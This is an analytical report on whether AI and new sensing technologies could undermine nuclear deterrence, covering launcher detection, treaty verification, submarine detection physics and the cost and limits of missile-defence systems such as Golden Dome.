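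A state that doubts its launchers would survive may do more than hide them. Loss expects that North Korea would rely more on storing warheads with their missiles and on letting local commanders fire, which is one of the risky responses that theorists predict. He notes that China could begin to fear for its own small arsenal if North Korea also built more missiles and the United States expanded its ability to find them.

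The United States has also started to face the problem of hiding launchers. Its army and marines are putting conventional missile launchers in the Pacific, and Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that interfering with Chinese surveillance could be crucial to whether they can operate there.

### Checking treaties and finding secret nuclear work

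Tools that find launchers can also reassure governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system of inspections and records, called safeguards, to check that states do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material and equipment to weapons. It has used satellite images to watch North Korea's nuclear programme almost from the beginning, according to C4ISRNET's *Nuclear tests or corn harvests* (2017), and can do so without anyone on the ground. Private experts now do similar work. Wilson describes them using commercial images to identify weapon sites and monitor missile movements, and in 2019 major news outlets relied on their findings about North Korea, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

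AI could extend monitoring from known nuclear sites to whole countries. A program can compare new satellite images with old ones and flag fresh digging, power lines or security fences. Analysts can then look for signs that a state is building an undeclared nuclear plant. But satellite images don't show what is inside a building, and one that could hold uranium enrichment equipment may look much like a warehouse. Inspectors would still have to visit to find out.

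A program far too unreliable for a disarming strike could still be very useful for safeguards, provided people check its results. Secret nuclear sites are even rarer than launchers, so a program that is right 99% of the time would again produce mostly false alarms. For the IAEA, though, a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time or, at worst, leads to an awkward request for an inspection. The agency may also find a missed site in the next set of images, whereas an attacker who misses a launcher may lose a city and has no second chance.

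Verification can also tolerate delay. Checking a treaty that limits each side to 100 launchers takes an occasional reliable count, and a week-old count may be good enough. An old image of a launcher on the road is almost useless for targeting, because a launcher driving nonstop at 30 km/h could in principle be 720 km away a day later. Old images of silos, bases and tunnel entrances remain useful because those places do not move.

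Verifying how many launchers a country has is hard to do without helping a possible attacker. To avoid counting the same launcher twice, an observer has to tell launchers apart or see them all at about the same time. Either method requires knowing where they are, at least briefly. The same problem arose with China's silos. Independent researchers found them in commercial satellite images, which revealed how fast China's arsenal was growing, but CSIS concludes that Beijing must now expect the silos to be targets.

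A verified total can weaken deterrence even if it reveals no locations. Li explains that China protected its older missiles in fixed positions partly by not disclosing how many it had, so an attacker could never be sure of having found them all. An attacker that has located 20 launchers has reason to hesitate if there might be 30, but if inspectors have confirmed a total of 20, it knows it has found every one. States with small arsenals therefore have more to lose from a precise count than states with large ones.

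Images collected to verify a treaty could also help to train targeting software. Loss's first objection to AI recognition was the shortage of real pictures of launchers, and a treaty that required states to display their launchers to satellites would supply labelled ones. Years of such images could reveal a unit's habits as well.

Treaty designers can reduce these risks by having human inspectors count launchers at their bases at agreed times, then giving the launchers time to disperse before anyone publishes the count. They could also limit the detail of the images the parties share. These safeguards would not stop a state from using its own satellites however it liked, so they would mainly prevent a treaty from making the problem worse.

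The security dilemma applies to surveillance satellites too. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) summarises research by two Chinese authors who saw American work on space-based radar, missile defences and the movement of American missile submarines to the Pacific as evidence of an aggressive strategy. China would be unable to distinguish a radar that tracked its launchers only to verify a treaty from one that tracked them in order to attack.

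## Technical studies of finding submarines

A state that has lost its silos and mobile launchers can still retaliate from the sea. A navy can sink a ballistic-missile submarine fairly easily, but has to find it first. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an MIT undergraduate thesis, points out that long-range missiles make the search much harder. The American Trident missile can fly about 12,000 km, so a submarine could strike Beijing from most of the Pacific or Indian Ocean, the Mediterranean or part of the eastern Atlantic.

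Navies already hunt submarines to protect convoys and aircraft carriers, but that only requires keeping the submarines away. A disarming strike requires finding every missile submarine at sea.

### How passive sonar works

Navies mostly find submarines by listening, because sound can travel a long way in seawater, while light and radio waves fade quickly. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones and software to detect the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits nothing, so the submarine gets no warning. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, which works better against quiet submarines. But a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*), so it has a chance to avoid the sonar.

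Engineers measure sound in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power, and an increase of 3 means about twice the power. A passive sensor detects a submarine if

sound emitted − loss over distance − background noise + processing gain ≥ detection threshold

The processing gain comes from combining many microphones and listening for longer. The threshold is how much a signal must stand out before the software reports it. A lower threshold detects more submarines but also produces more false alarms, the same trade-off Schelling described for missile warning.

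Suppose a submarine emits 120 decibels, measured a metre away, and the background noise is 60. Signal processing adds 25, and the detection threshold is 5. The sensor can then detect the sound even if it loses 120 − 60 + 25 − 5 = 80 decibels on the way. Near the submarine, sound spreads in a growing sphere and loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. At that rate, it loses 80 decibels over 10 km. Once the sound fills the water between the surface and the seabed, it can only spread sideways, in a growing cylinder, and loses only 3 decibels each time the distance doubles.

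If AI improves the processing by 3 decibels, the range grows by about 1.4 times with spherical spreading and doubles with cylindrical spreading.

| | Range | Area one sensor covers | Sensors needed for 20 million square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 km | 314 square km | about 64,000 |
| 3 decibels better, spherical spreading | 14 km | 628 square km | about 32,000 |
| 3 decibels better, cylindrical spreading beyond 10 km | 20 km | 1,257 square km | about 16,000 |

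Stefanick says American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square km of ocean, so 20 million square km is a cautious figure. The sensor numbers are also too low, because the circles that the sensors cover must overlap to leave no gaps. A 3-decibel gain is a real improvement, but the ocean is still far too large to cover with sensors of this kind.

A moving searcher gains less, because the width of the strip it sweeps grows with the range, not its square. An attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines, would need 5.7 years to sweep 20 million square km once at 20 km/h with a 10 km range. Stefanick explains that because the target may move into water already searched, a random search takes about three times as long to reach a 95% chance of success, or 17 years in this case. The 3-decibel gain would cut this to 12 years with spherical spreading or 9 with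 cylindrical. A hundred submarines with the original sonar would need about two months.

Conditions at sea can easily cancel such a gain. Stefanick cites measurements in which small changes of direction altered the loss by 20 to 30 decibels near Hainan, where China bases missile submarines. In the Barents Sea, background noise has recently been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases. Another 10 decibels would cut the range in the example from 10 km to about 3 km. Warmer water will also shorten detection ranges in most of the areas modelled in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024).

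### Which new technologies could help

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), an article in International Security, examines whether emerging technologies could expose missile submarines to a disarming strike. Sanchez considers quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds that only AI applied to passive sonar signals improves detection, and he calls the advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. He limits this conclusion to forces that are survivable today, so it does not apply to navies whose submarines are already easy to find.

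Coy and Stefanick help explain why the other technologies fall short. Magnetic sensors detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Coy calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive would have only slightly more than twice the range. One detector for US Navy helicopters already relies on quantum effects, and its maker claims a range of 1,200 metres. Stefanick mentions claims that newer quantum sensors could reach 6 km, which is five times as far and would require about 125 times the sensitivity. A sensor that sensitive would also pick up more natural disturbances and be easier to fool with decoys.

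Radar satellites can sometimes detect the traces a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. This works best when the submarine is fast and shallow, but missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could detect them reliably without many false alarms. Lasers on satellites can reach below the surface, but clouds block them, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50% to nearly 80%. A satellite moving at 7 km a second would also have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. Any other object of that size would look like a submarine.

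AI can help more with passive sonar because much of the work is recognising faint patterns. A program trained on recordings might separate a submarine's steady tones from the sounds of passing ships, whales and waves better than older software. It could also let operators lower the detection threshold without getting too many false alarms.

But false alarms remain a serious problem in a search this large. A sensor network may check for a submarine thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million checks an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would still produce 240 false contacts a day. Tracking software is used to link contacts into a submarine's path, and false contacts can produce convincing false paths. According to Stefanick, theory shows that tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense. More powerful AI hardware would not remove that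 limit, although better recognition could reduce the number of false alarms.

Submarines have also become quieter, and Stefanick thinks passive detection ranges have been shrinking despite better processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, presumably because neither had heard the other. AI will help missile submarines too, since their crews use passive sonar to listen for hunters. *AI below the waterline* (2026), a shorter Brookings assessment by Bruce Jones and David Victor, likewise concludes that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent", at least "for now".

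### The claim of a 5% chance of escape

Predictions of transparent oceans began well before the current wave of AI. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported that new sensors and greater computing power were making submarines much easier to detect. A more recent article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI could let navies predict submarine movements instead of just reacting to contacts. Asia Times reports a forecast by the researcher David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

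In a study published in August 2025, a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system it had built to find submarines. The system combines data from sonar buoys, underwater microphones, and measurements of water temperature and salinity to map the underwater environment in real time, then gives the crew simple recommendations. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), the system located its target in about 95% of computer simulations, and its designers say it can cope with zigzag courses, decoys and drones.

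Some Chinese articles describe such a system as reducing a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Asia Times quotes Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, who say this would require several layers of linked active and passive sensors. The system would presumably also need a lot of data on the sounds of its target submarines, which navies take care to conceal.

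A simulation can test whether software combines its inputs sensibly, but the result depends on how its designers represent the ocean, the submarine and the captain's decisions. DW describes no trial at sea and gives no false-alarm rate. A helicopter institute is also presumably thinking of searching a limited area after another sensor has suggested that a submarine is there, which is much easier than finding one somewhere in the Pacific. A convincing trial would use a real submarine whose captain was trying to escape, last for weeks over a large area, and count every false contact.

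Even if the 95% figure is accurate, an attacker would face considerable risk. If eight missile submarines were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of locating each one, it would miss at least one about a third of the time. The attacker would also have to track the submarines it found and sink them before they fired. Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare specialist who spoke to DW, expects AI to improve submarine hunting but considers a fully networked system optimistic for now.

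### Why some submarines are more exposed

American missile submarines can reach deep, open ocean directly from port. They patrol largely without escorts, because the size of the ocean makes a search impractical. Russian and Chinese submarines start near the territory of American allies and are noisier, so American attack submarines may detect them as they leave. Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines close to home in protected seas called bastions, where ships, aircraft, mines and sensors can threaten any forces hunting them. China probably uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and Russia the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

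Covering a smaller sea takes fewer sensors. In the earlier example, a bastion of 500,000 square km would require about 1,600 sensors before the improvement, and 800 or 400 after it. An opponent with 400 sensors there could threaten the submarines inside. The same number would cover less than 3% of the 20 million square km open to American submarines.

Whether this endangers Russian and Chinese submarines depends on who can install and maintain the sensors. Stefanick argues that the state with the nearby coast has most of the advantages. It can connect sensors to shore by cable, repair them, recharge its drones and fly patrol aircraft overhead. It can also use active sonar freely, because it doesn't mind revealing that it is guarding its own waters. An American submarine trying to stay hidden has to rely on passive sonar.

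The longer the hunter searches, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. If the hunter has a 5% chance each day of finding the missile submarine and the defender has a 20% chance each day of finding the hunter, the defender has about a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, chance of succeeding first. Doubling the defender's daily chance to 40% raises this to about 89%. Even if the hunter finds and follows the missile submarine, the submarine can lead it past a field of sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

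Decoys also help the defender. Sound loses some of its distinguishing features over long distances in shallow water, so a recording of a real submarine may fool a distant listener. Russia has designed an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail, although no independent source confirms how well it works.

Bastions can fail. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that during the Cold War an American attack submarine followed each Soviet missile submarine at sea and that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet boats were noisy, and the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 by late 2022. Stefanick thinks an acoustic advantage of that size is very unlikely to return. Newer Russian submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones.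 The noise level of Chinese boats is less certain, but a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not count on finding them once a crisis began.

Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines faster than it threatens them for at least the next 20 years. His argument is convincing for American boats, which do not need a bastion. For China and Russia, it assumes they can keep control of the air and sea surface over their bastions, but they might lose that control in a long war. Protecting a bastion also ties up ships and attack submarines they would want elsewhere. An American campaign against Chinese attack submarines could threaten nearby missile submarines and cause inadvertent escalation, even if Washington has no plan to disarm China.

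### Drones and choke points

Underwater drones might let a navy follow submarines without risking crews. To follow a missile submarine, a drone must match its speed, stay quiet and keep going for weeks, but most drones run on batteries. One drone, the Surrogat, has an advertised range of about 1,400 km. A missile submarine travelling at 9 km/h for ten weeks covers about 15,000 km, so a drone with that range would have to recharge about ten times or hand over to another drone. The energy needed to overcome drag on each kilometre rises with the square of the speed. If the submarine doubled its speed and the drone kept up, the drone's range would fall to about a quarter, or 350 km, and its battery would run out in less than a day.

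Communication is another weakness. A single passive sensor gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so it must outmanoeuvre its target or combine its readings with those of other sensors. Radio barely works underwater, and sound messages are slow and may reveal the drone. In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Jones describes "basic problems of physics" that limit how far and fast drones can travel and how much they can communicate. Engineering has also been slow. In July the US government's auditors found that the Orca, a very large American drone, was about five years late.

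Autonomy software would reduce the need for communication, but it would have to cope with currents, fishing nets and a target that tries to escape. Stefanick expects this to favour the defender for the foreseeable future, because patrolling familiar waters on a set route is much easier than following a submarine across an ocean.

Drones and fixed sensors are more useful at choke points, the narrow passages a submarine must use to reach open water. Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* proposes concentrating unmanned sensors there and in an opponent's home waters, which would free American attack submarines from much of the searching. Stefanick reports a Chinese navy study of the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between Japanese islands through which Chinese submarines can reach the Pacific.

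| Type of sensor | Predicted range against a slow submarine, listening for its general noise | Predicted range, listening for particular tones |
|---|---|---|
| Large array on the seabed | 5–52 km | 30–63 km |
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–3 km | 1–6 km |

Spanning the strait would take two seabed arrays at the longest range in the table and 25 at 5 km, the shortest range for such arrays. These ranges were calculated for deep water near the strait, and shallow water would usually shorten them. AI could make a substantial difference, because doubling a range that is already 30 km might close a gap that submarines now use.

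A choke-point sensor detects a submarine only as it passes. A submarine leaving at 9 km/h could be up to 216 km away after a day and 1,500 km away after a week. Unless something follows it, the hunter soon has to search the open ocean again. The other side can also jam the sensors or attack their cables. Choke-point sensors have far fewer chances to detect American submarines, which can reach the open ocean without passing through a hostile strait.

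China is building its own sensor networks, which could make American attack submarines easier to find. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network that would track submarines across several seas. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports on a Reuters investigation that examined the movements of 42 Chinese research ships over five years. At least eight of them mapped the seabed, and the surveys concentrated on militarily important waters, including those near Guam and Hawaii. *Mike Horowitz Testimony* (Horowitz, 2026), given to a US congressional commission, discusses underwater drones and the Transparent Oceans initiative as two areas of China's undersea modernisation. Horowitz warns that greater Chinese undersea capacity would make it much harder to deter China over Taiwan, but he calls his conclusions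 tentative because public information is limited.

In *Fighting into the Bastions*, Clark and Walton (2023) expect that American submarines approaching defended waters will need teams of drones and other systems to deceive, disrupt or destroy enemy sensors. If they are right, drones may help hide submarines as much as they help find them.

### What would make submarines vulnerable

A much larger gain in sensitivity could overturn Sanchez's finding. With spherical spreading, a 20-decibel gain would increase the detection range tenfold and the area each sensor covers a hundredfold, cutting the 64,000 sensors in the example to about 640. A major navy might be able to afford that many. But 20 decibels is a hundredfold improvement in sensitivity, and quieter submarines or noisier seas could offset much of it.

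Smaller advances could also add up. At an assumed $1 million per sensor, including its share of the communications, the original network would cost $64 billion. If AI doubled the sensors' range and cut hardware costs tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, the price would fall to $1.6 billion. Such combined gains are a stronger reason for concern than any single improvement in sonar, but powering the sensors, keeping false alarms low and protecting the network during a crisis would be harder than buying them. The submarines' owner would probably notice thousands of new sensors and respond with jamming or decoys.

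The Hoover Institution suggests that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, but says they all face substantial development problems. Sanchez's forecast for the coming decades is more certain where it rests on physical limits, such as how magnetic fields weaken with distance, than where it depends on future sensor costs or how well AI will handle noise.

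The number of submarines at sea also affects how soon a threat could emerge. Suppose a future network gave an attacker a 50% chance of tracking and sinking any one submarine. If each attempt were independent, the attacker would have about a 0.4% chance of destroying all of a fleet's submarines at sea if there were eight of them. Britain and France have only four missile submarines each. If either country had just one on patrol, the attacker would have a 50% chance of eliminating its force at sea. A network could therefore seriously threaten a smaller fleet before it posed much danger to the American one.

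## Technical studies of missile defence

A state that cannot find all of a rival's launchers and submarines might still hope to shoot down the missiles fired from those it missed. The main threat is the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 km and travels mostly through space. An ICBM fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes.

### Interception in three phases

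The boost phase, when the missile's engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The exhaust is easy to see, and a hit at this stage can stop all of the missile's warheads. But an interceptor launched from land, sea or air usually has to start within about 500 km of the point where it will hit the missile, less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. To protect the US East Coast from some North Korean launch sites, land-based interceptors would have to be in China or Russia.

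In the midcourse phase, the engines have stopped and the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may give the defender time for more than one shot. Decoys are hard to tell from warheads in this phase because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead when there is no air to slow it. An attacker can release balloons that look like warheads, or hide the warhead inside one of many balloons.

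The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, and it lasts less than a minute. Air strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors therefore have to be close to the target and can protect only a small area, such as a city or a command post.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now defending the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead in midcourse by steering into it.

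### How many interceptors a defence needs

These interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, or 55% of the time. If each has a 56% chance of success and shots are independent, the probability that four shots at one warhead all miss is 0.44⁴, or about 4%. Firing four shots at each of 50 warheads would take 200 interceptors, and about two warheads would still get through on average. The chance of stopping all 50 would be about 15%.

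If the defence fires four interceptors at each object, ten convincing decoys for each warhead would raise the number of objects from 50 to 550 and the number of interceptors needed from 200 to 2,200. The 44 existing interceptors could engage 11 objects, or one warhead and its ten decoys.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because one cause can make every shot miss. All the kill vehicles may share a design flaw, or a radar may direct all of them to the same decoy. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a shared failure, and the average success rate for a single shot is still 56%. About one of the 50 warheads then gets through nine times out of ten, and all 50 get through the other time. Firing more interceptors at each warhead cannot raise the chance of stopping it above 90%.

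The 55% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 tests. The true rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 77%, and at 32% about 11 of the 50 warheads would get through. The tests were easier than a war would be. Only two used targets that imitated the warheads of ICBM-range missiles, and none involved several attacking missiles. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly. The Pentagon's testing office nevertheless concludes that the full system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

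Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better in combat. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own, and the defenders seem to have stopped 60% to 80% of the rest. That rate was a success against conventional warheads but would be catastrophic against nuclear ones. The Iranian missiles also flew at less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead.

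### Where AI could help

AI could help defenders track missiles, pick out warheads and decide which interceptor to fire at which target. A single satellite detects a missile as a moving point of heat but cannot measure its distance. Software has to find the same point in other satellites' data to work out the missile's path in three dimensions. This matching is harder when many missiles are in flight, and AI might do it faster and more reliably.

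The US Space Development Agency is building a network of at least 300 to 500 missile-warning satellites in low orbit. Each can watch a given area for only about ten minutes before it moves on. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, expects the programme to cost nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029 (*Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026), and each satellite will need replacing after about five years. GAO found that the agency had overestimated how ready its technology was, and that the Pentagon had no reliable estimate of the network's lifetime cost. Raytheon, one of the contractors, gave up a contract for seven satellites after it underestimated the software work. These management and engineering problems don't show that the idea is unsound. According to the agency, its demonstration satellites have already tracked a short-range missile throughout its flight.

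Telling warheads from decoys is a harder problem, and solving it would save far more interceptors. A program might identify a balloon because it cools faster than a warhead or wobbles differently. In the example with 50 warheads and 500 decoys, suppose the program classifies each object correctly nine times out of ten. The defence would fire at 45 warheads and 50 decoys, so it would need 380 interceptors instead of 2,200. But it would not fire at the other five warheads, and about seven would get through instead of two. Operators could reduce that number by setting the program to treat more doubtful objects as warheads, but the defence would then need more interceptors.

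As with mobile launchers, a shortage of training examples might make a real program do much worse than 90%. An attacker can test some decoys on the ground, where nobody else can observe them. When American tests included decoys, the designers made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. A program trained on such tests could fail against an opponent whose decoys looked like the warhead.

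Some limits are unrelated to software. The warhead appears only as a point to the kill vehicle's sensor until a few seconds before impact, which leaves a program little detail to analyse. An attacker could also blind the radars by detonating a nuclear weapon in space. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across that the older American tracking radars could not penetrate.

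Better assignment could save many interceptors. If the defence fires one interceptor at each warhead, checks the result and fires again only after a miss, up to four shots, it needs an average of 86 interceptors for 50 warheads. Firing four at every warhead from the start would take 200 and let the same number of warheads through. Checking after each shot requires sensors that can confirm a kill, and the American Physical Society doubts that the current ones can do so reliably. The United States has never tested this method with its system.

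### Space-based interceptors and Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack. The order calls for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the boost phase. These interceptors would not need a base near the launch site, but they would keep moving, and at any moment most would be too far from the launch site to reach a missile in time.

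Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimate how many interceptors such a system would need. They consider interceptor speeds of 4, 6 and 8 km a second, and delays of 15 to 45 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's release. The other inputs are the missile's burn time, the number of missiles, the size of the launch area and the highest latitude to cover.

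If the launch area is small, a simplified version of the calculation is

N = M × 4R² sin L / [v(b − t)]²

Here N is the number of interceptors and M the number of missiles launched together. R is the Earth's radius, L the highest latitude covered, v the interceptor's speed, b the burn time and t the release time. An interceptor can travel a distance of v(b − t) before the missile's engines stop. The formula squares this distance, so halving the time available quadruples the number of interceptors.

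For four missiles launched from North Korea, interceptors that travel at 4 km a second and a release time of 30 seconds, the formula gives these results:

| Missile's burn time | Time left to intercept | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 seconds (North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15) | 259 seconds | 1,036 km | about 400 |
| 190 seconds (estimate for a Chinese solid-fuelled missile) | 160 seconds | 640 km | about 1,100 |
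| 100 seconds (a hypothetical fast-burning missile) | 70 seconds | 280 km | about 5,600 |

The last row matches Stein and colleagues' figure of more than 5,000 interceptors for a handful of North Korean missiles. They chose the 100-second missile to show how much burn time matters and do not claim that North Korea can build it now. However, they cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a missile would have to be only 5% heavier to burn out in 100 seconds. A modest change to the missile could therefore force the defender to build many times more interceptors.

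China has silo fields with about 100 missiles each. Stopping a launch from the densest field would take several thousand interceptors under the most favourable assumptions and tens of thousands under less favourable ones. By comparison, Starlink, the largest existing satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The model includes only one interceptor for each missile, so a second shot at each would double the number of interceptors needed.

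Stein and colleagues assume that an interceptor costs $1.3 million, which they call the extreme low end, and that launching it costs about $4,200 per kilogram. If each satellite weighed 600 kg, as the American Physical Society's assumptions imply, the 5,600 interceptors in the table would cost about $21 billion to build and launch. About a fifth would fall out of orbit or fail each year, and replacing them would cost another $4 billion a year. Across all their scenarios, the initial cost ranges from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

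They estimate that a defence against Russia's new Sarmat missile would cost much less, at about $4 billion plus $115 million a year. The annual figure seems to be a mistake, because replacing a fifth of the satellites each year would cost about $800 million. This defence would also let most of the warheads through, because it could hit some missiles only after they had released nearly all their warheads.

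The American Physical Society makes less generous assumptions, including time for the interceptors to accelerate, so its estimates are higher. It estimates that defending against ten Hwasong-15s launched together would require 4,000 interceptors if they fire almost automatically and 5,500 if someone has 30 seconds to decide. For ten Hwasong-18s, which are solid-fuelled and burn for about 170 seconds, the estimates are 16,000 and 36,000.

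Faster software could save a great deal of money, but part of the saving would come from removing human judgement. Stein and colleagues say a 15-second release time would leave almost no time for a decision. The system might attack a peaceful space launch, or an opponent might fire cheap rockets to use up the interceptors. A mistake over North Korea would be especially dangerous because many interceptions would take place over China.

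The attacker also has a cost advantage. The American Physical Society estimates that a system of 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. It also estimates that if the attacker added one missile, for about $20 million, the defender would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much. If AI cut the defender's costs tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts for military hardware, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1. Cheaper commercial launches might reduce it further, but military programmes have not yet achieved such savings.

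The government's plans have become more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its first stage, due by 2028, would rely mostly on existing equipment. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, this stage is meant to deter an attack on the country's leaders or a limited strike by a state such as North Korea. Guetlein expects the programme to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully carries out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, says the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the competition to write the software that would coordinate the armed satellites. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with space-based interceptors if they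 prove unaffordable.

### Whether a limited defence helps stability

Supporters of a limited defence think it could stop small attacks without threatening the deterrents of Russia or China. It might save a city from an accidental or unauthorised launch, which threats of retaliation cannot deter because no government ordered it. It could also make a small coercive strike less attractive. The Heritage Foundation (2025) wants defences against limited attacks that are intended to influence American decisions. If a leader expects to stop one or two missiles, an opponent gains less by threatening to fire them, and the leader is under less pressure to destroy them on the ground.

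Defending command posts and leaders also protects the ability to retaliate, which Schelling considered much more achievable than protecting cities. On this reasoning, the first stage of Golden Dome could be less threatening than the full shield, as long as its interceptors cover only a few places.

A "limited" missile attack can still involve many warheads. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each. A coercive Russian or Chinese strike might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, and an unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine about 100 warheads. If four interceptors were fired at each warhead, the coercive strike would require 240 interceptors and the submarine launch about 400, before counting any decoys. Even one missile launched by accident could carry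 ten warheads and use up 40 of the 44 interceptors now in place.

A defence large enough for such attacks would look threatening to China. The American Physical Society notes that the United States planned to have 60 ships able to carry missile-defence interceptors by late 2023. Together with the interceptors on land, these ships could give the United States far more interceptors than China would have missiles left after an American first strike. Interceptors in orbit would look even more threatening, because those able to reach North Korean missiles could also reach Chinese ones and could destroy satellites.

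Rivals may start building more weapons years before a US missile defence system can intercept any missiles, but the system would dependably protect the country from nuclear attack only if it became nearly perfect.

Garwin and others have proposed putting interceptors on drones off North Korea's coast, where they could be too far away to threaten current Russian or Chinese ICBMs. The drones might stop a Hwasong-15, but their interceptors would be too slow to protect all of the United States from a Hwasong-18. The system's short reach would reassure Russia and China, but it also makes the system easier for North Korea to defeat.

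### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the case against large defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side only limited defences against ICBMs. The treaty was meant to prevent a cycle in which one side built interceptors and the other built more missiles to overwhelm them. The competition continued anyway, and each superpower went on to deploy more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

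President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the United States urgently needed a defence against states such as North Korea. In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025) points out that policy changed less than the withdrawal might suggest. The Obama administration, for example, still declined to build defences against coercive strikes by Russia or China, partly because it expected both to become more cooperative. Supporters of wider defences can reasonably say that this restraint did not produce that cooperation.

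However, Russia and China had little reason to rely on American restraint once no treaty required it. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat that missile defences should address. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the results of voluntary restraint show what a binding limit could achieve.

### Russian and Chinese responses

Russian President Vladimir Putin has presented several new weapons as answers to American missile defences. They include a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and the Sarmat ballistic missile. Their designs fit that explanation, since the drone avoids missile defences altogether and Putin has suggested that the Sarmat can approach over the South Pole, away from most American radars.

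The methods also follow older plans. Stein and colleagues describe how Soviet scientists in the 1980s proposed an "asymmetric response" to President Reagan's planned shield. The Soviet Union would attack the defences directly and add more varied missiles to get past them. Chinese officials reportedly said they would do the same.

Yet Russia does not need new weapons to defeat the present American system. At four shots per warhead, its 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads, about as many as a single Sarmat is likely to carry. Fear of future defences better explains the new weapons, because a missile takes a decade or more to develop and must remain useful for at least another decade. The Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile, so Russia would probably have built some successor anyway. The conventional weakness that Horowitz stresses may be another motive.

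China has stronger reasons to worry about existing defences, because its surviving force could be small. CSIS's upper estimate is that about 30 mobile warheads would survive. Stopping them would take 120 interceptors, with four fired at each warhead, if China used no decoys. The Pentagon reports that China's armed forces justify multiple warheads, decoys and glide vehicles as ways to overcome missile defences.

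The hundreds of new Chinese silos are harder to attribute to missile defence alone. More missiles would help overwhelm interceptors, but they would also force an attacker to use more warheads in a first strike. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has argued that China built the silos to upset American nuclear planning. China may also want a larger arsenal to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Limits on American interceptors would therefore remove one reason for China's build-up, but Beijing would probably also want limits on the American weapons that can destroy its silos.

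## Tests of AI at finding and repairing software flaws

AI can already find and repair software flaws of the kind an intruder might use to block a launch order, and several organisations have measured how well it does this. Most tested it on commercial or freely available software, so their results apply only partly to nuclear command networks.

### From finding a flaw to removing it

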